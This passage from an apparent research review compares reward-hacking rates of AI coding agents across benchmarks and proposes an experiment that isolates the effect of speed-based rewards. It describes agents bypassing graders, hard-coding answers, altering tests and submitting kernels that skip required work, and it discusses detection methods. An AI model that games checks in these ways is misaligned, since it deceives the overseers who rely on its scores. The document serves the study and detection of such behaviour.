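| Model | Making programs faster | Log analysis | File reconstruction | Data pipelines |
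|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 15.8% | 14.0% | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| o3 | 14.5% | 13.2% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All seven models with an overall cheating rate above 3% cheated most on the speed tasks, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points more than on log analysis. Each model attempted ten instances of each task family. If each instance had six scored steps, one step is worth 1.7 points, so the differences amount to about one step at most. Thaman also graded success on every family as pass or fail, so the speed tasks differ in subject matter but don't test an open-ended speed score.

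Difficulty had a clearer effect. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with the same opportunities to cheat, and all 13 models cheated more on them. o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0% to 1.2%. Four measures, including restricting access to files and protecting the grading code, lowered the average rate across models from 6.5% to 0.8%, without a significant drop in how often models succeeded honestly. Both results support METR's explanations for RE-Bench, since either difficulty or access to the scoring code can change the cheating rate even when speed counts the same way.

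*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,300 runs at 20 very long software tasks. Agents took at least one step towards an exploit in 13.8% of the runs and submitted a clear bypass of the grader in 10.2%, though none of the bypasses earned a reward. The suite includes a GPU kernel and another program that must beat fixed performance limits, but the exploit attempts clustered on tasks that rebuild existing software, where an agent can try to copy or encode the original's answers. Bypass rates differed widely between models, with GPT-5.5 submitting a bypass in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

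Reward hacking rates can be high even when speed isn't scored. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted by the researchers. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest reward hacking rate, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 76.1%. Five of the seven rates exceeded 50%. A planted shortcut is probably easier to find than an unintended loophole, so these rates aren't directly comparable to GSO's.

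*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, warns against combining different kinds of cases into one rate. It recommends that researchers report what they counted, how many independent runs they made, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. By those standards, almost none of the rates above are comparable. METR counted failed attempts, GSO's 18% includes only patches that passed the correctness tests, and *Countdown-Code* divides by the number of passing answers.

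The hundred-step search by Zhao and colleagues is the closest to a matched comparison, although both of its sets of tasks used graded scores. Reward hacking was more common on the kernel tasks than on ALE-Bench, but for all three models, the visible improvement exceeded the real one by more on ALE-Bench. For GPT-5.1-Codex, this excess averaged 0.96 on kernels and 1.84 on ALE-Bench. The averages varied widely between runs, but there is no sign in them that speed scores produced larger false gains.

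### Scores that are too good

Cheating is easier to detect with an open-ended score, because an exploit can produce a value that no legitimate program could reach. METR looked for cheating on RE-Bench by searching for abnormally high scores, and Wafer's engineers examined their garbage kernel only because a speedup of 104 looked suspicious. On HCAST, a model gets the same perfect score of 1 whether it solves the task or replaces the evaluator, so METR needed another model to read the outputs.

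Looking for outliers finds only the exploits that succeed by a wide margin. When METR read every run on the three RE-Bench tasks, it found far more cases than the high scores had revealed, since many attempts had failed. A trainer could tolerate missing a failed attempt, which earns no reward, but missing a modest success is worse. The kernel that leaves out a small correction and reaches a speedup of 1.6 would look like good engineering, and GSO's falling rates suggest that such modest exploits are common. Conversely, a legitimate 64-fold speedup looks suspicious. METR used both of its methods only to choose runs for people to review, and reports that their false-positive rates were very high.

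A trainer can cap a speed reward without losing this source of evidence, as long as they also save the raw measurements. For example, the reward can count a speedup of at most 3 while the trainer records the raw reading of 18 for inspection.

A pass/fail result can also be implausible, if the tests include some that no program can pass without cheating. Thaman describes ImpossibleBench as using deliberately impossible test cases, so any pass must come from an exploit. A trainer could add a few such tasks to an evaluation and check for passes, but would have to keep them out of the reward, because training on them would reinforce only cheating. These tasks expose hard-coded answers and altered tests, but they wouldn't catch a program that computes the right answer to an ordinary task without doing the intended work.

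Held-out tests, a more common safeguard, had mixed results in EvilGenie. On the clear problems, seven of Claude Code's submissions passed all the visible tests by hard-coding or by using a heuristic. The held-out tests caught four of them but also flagged two legitimate attempts. The other three used heuristics that passed because the problem's tests, including the held-out ones, were poorly distributed. Gabor and colleagues found language-model judges more effective at detecting clear cases.

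### An experiment that varies only the reward

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on the same tasks with a pass/fail reward and with a speed reward, then counted the exploits from each. *CUDA Agent* compared milestone rewards with raw speedup rewards but didn't count exploits. *AutoTriton* and *Dr. Kernel* report exploit rates for the two types of reward, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the reward's effect.

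A suitable experiment would start every run from the same copy of one model. It would use the same kernel tasks, prompts, harness, correctness check, training algorithm and number of samples. The prompt would ask for a fast kernel in every run, since the request itself might encourage cheating. Every run would also need the same filter against copies of the reference, because a copy earns full marks under pass/fail. Four rewards, each paying 0 for an incorrect program, would separate most of the explanations:

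| Reward for a correct program | What it adds to the reward above it |
|---|---|
| 1 | |
| 1 if the measured speedup is at least 1.2, otherwise 0 | Dependence on the clock |
| Measured speedup, counted up to 3 | A ranking of correct programs |
| Measured speedup, without a limit | No ceiling |

If exploits became more frequent only at the last step, the lack of a cap would be the cause, and adding one would solve the problem. An increase at the second reward would support the argument about measurement, especially if the new exploits interfered with the timer. To test whether rewarding speed weakens the correctness check, the researchers would measure whether programs that compute less than the task requires become more common once speed counts.

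The speed requirement in the second reward also makes success rarer, and Thaman's results show that difficulty alone can increase cheating. The experiment would therefore need another pass/fail group with harder tasks, chosen so that the starting model succeeds about as often as it does under the speed requirement. If that group cheated just as much, difficulty rather than speed scoring would explain the increase.

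Counting exploits would require a second harness, because the one that gives the reward would miss any exploit it had mistakenly rewarded. Throughout training, the second harness would rerun the programs on hidden inputs and time them within a complete workload, and reviewers would read samples of the code without knowing which reward had been used. When every program in a pass/fail group passes, the group produces no update, so the models may have learned very different amounts after the same number of steps. Comparing the models at points where they write legitimate kernels equally well would show whether one reward led to more cheating at the same level of skill.

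Each reward would also need several runs, because discovering a loophole can change a whole run. Suppose the model finds an exploit in every run with one reward and in no run with another. Given that half the runs found an exploit, chance alone would produce that split one time in 20 with three runs per reward, and one time in 252 with five. In *Steering RL Training*, one run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. At that rate, five runs for each of the four rewards and the extra group would take about 300 GPU-hours, plus the time to measure the kernels.
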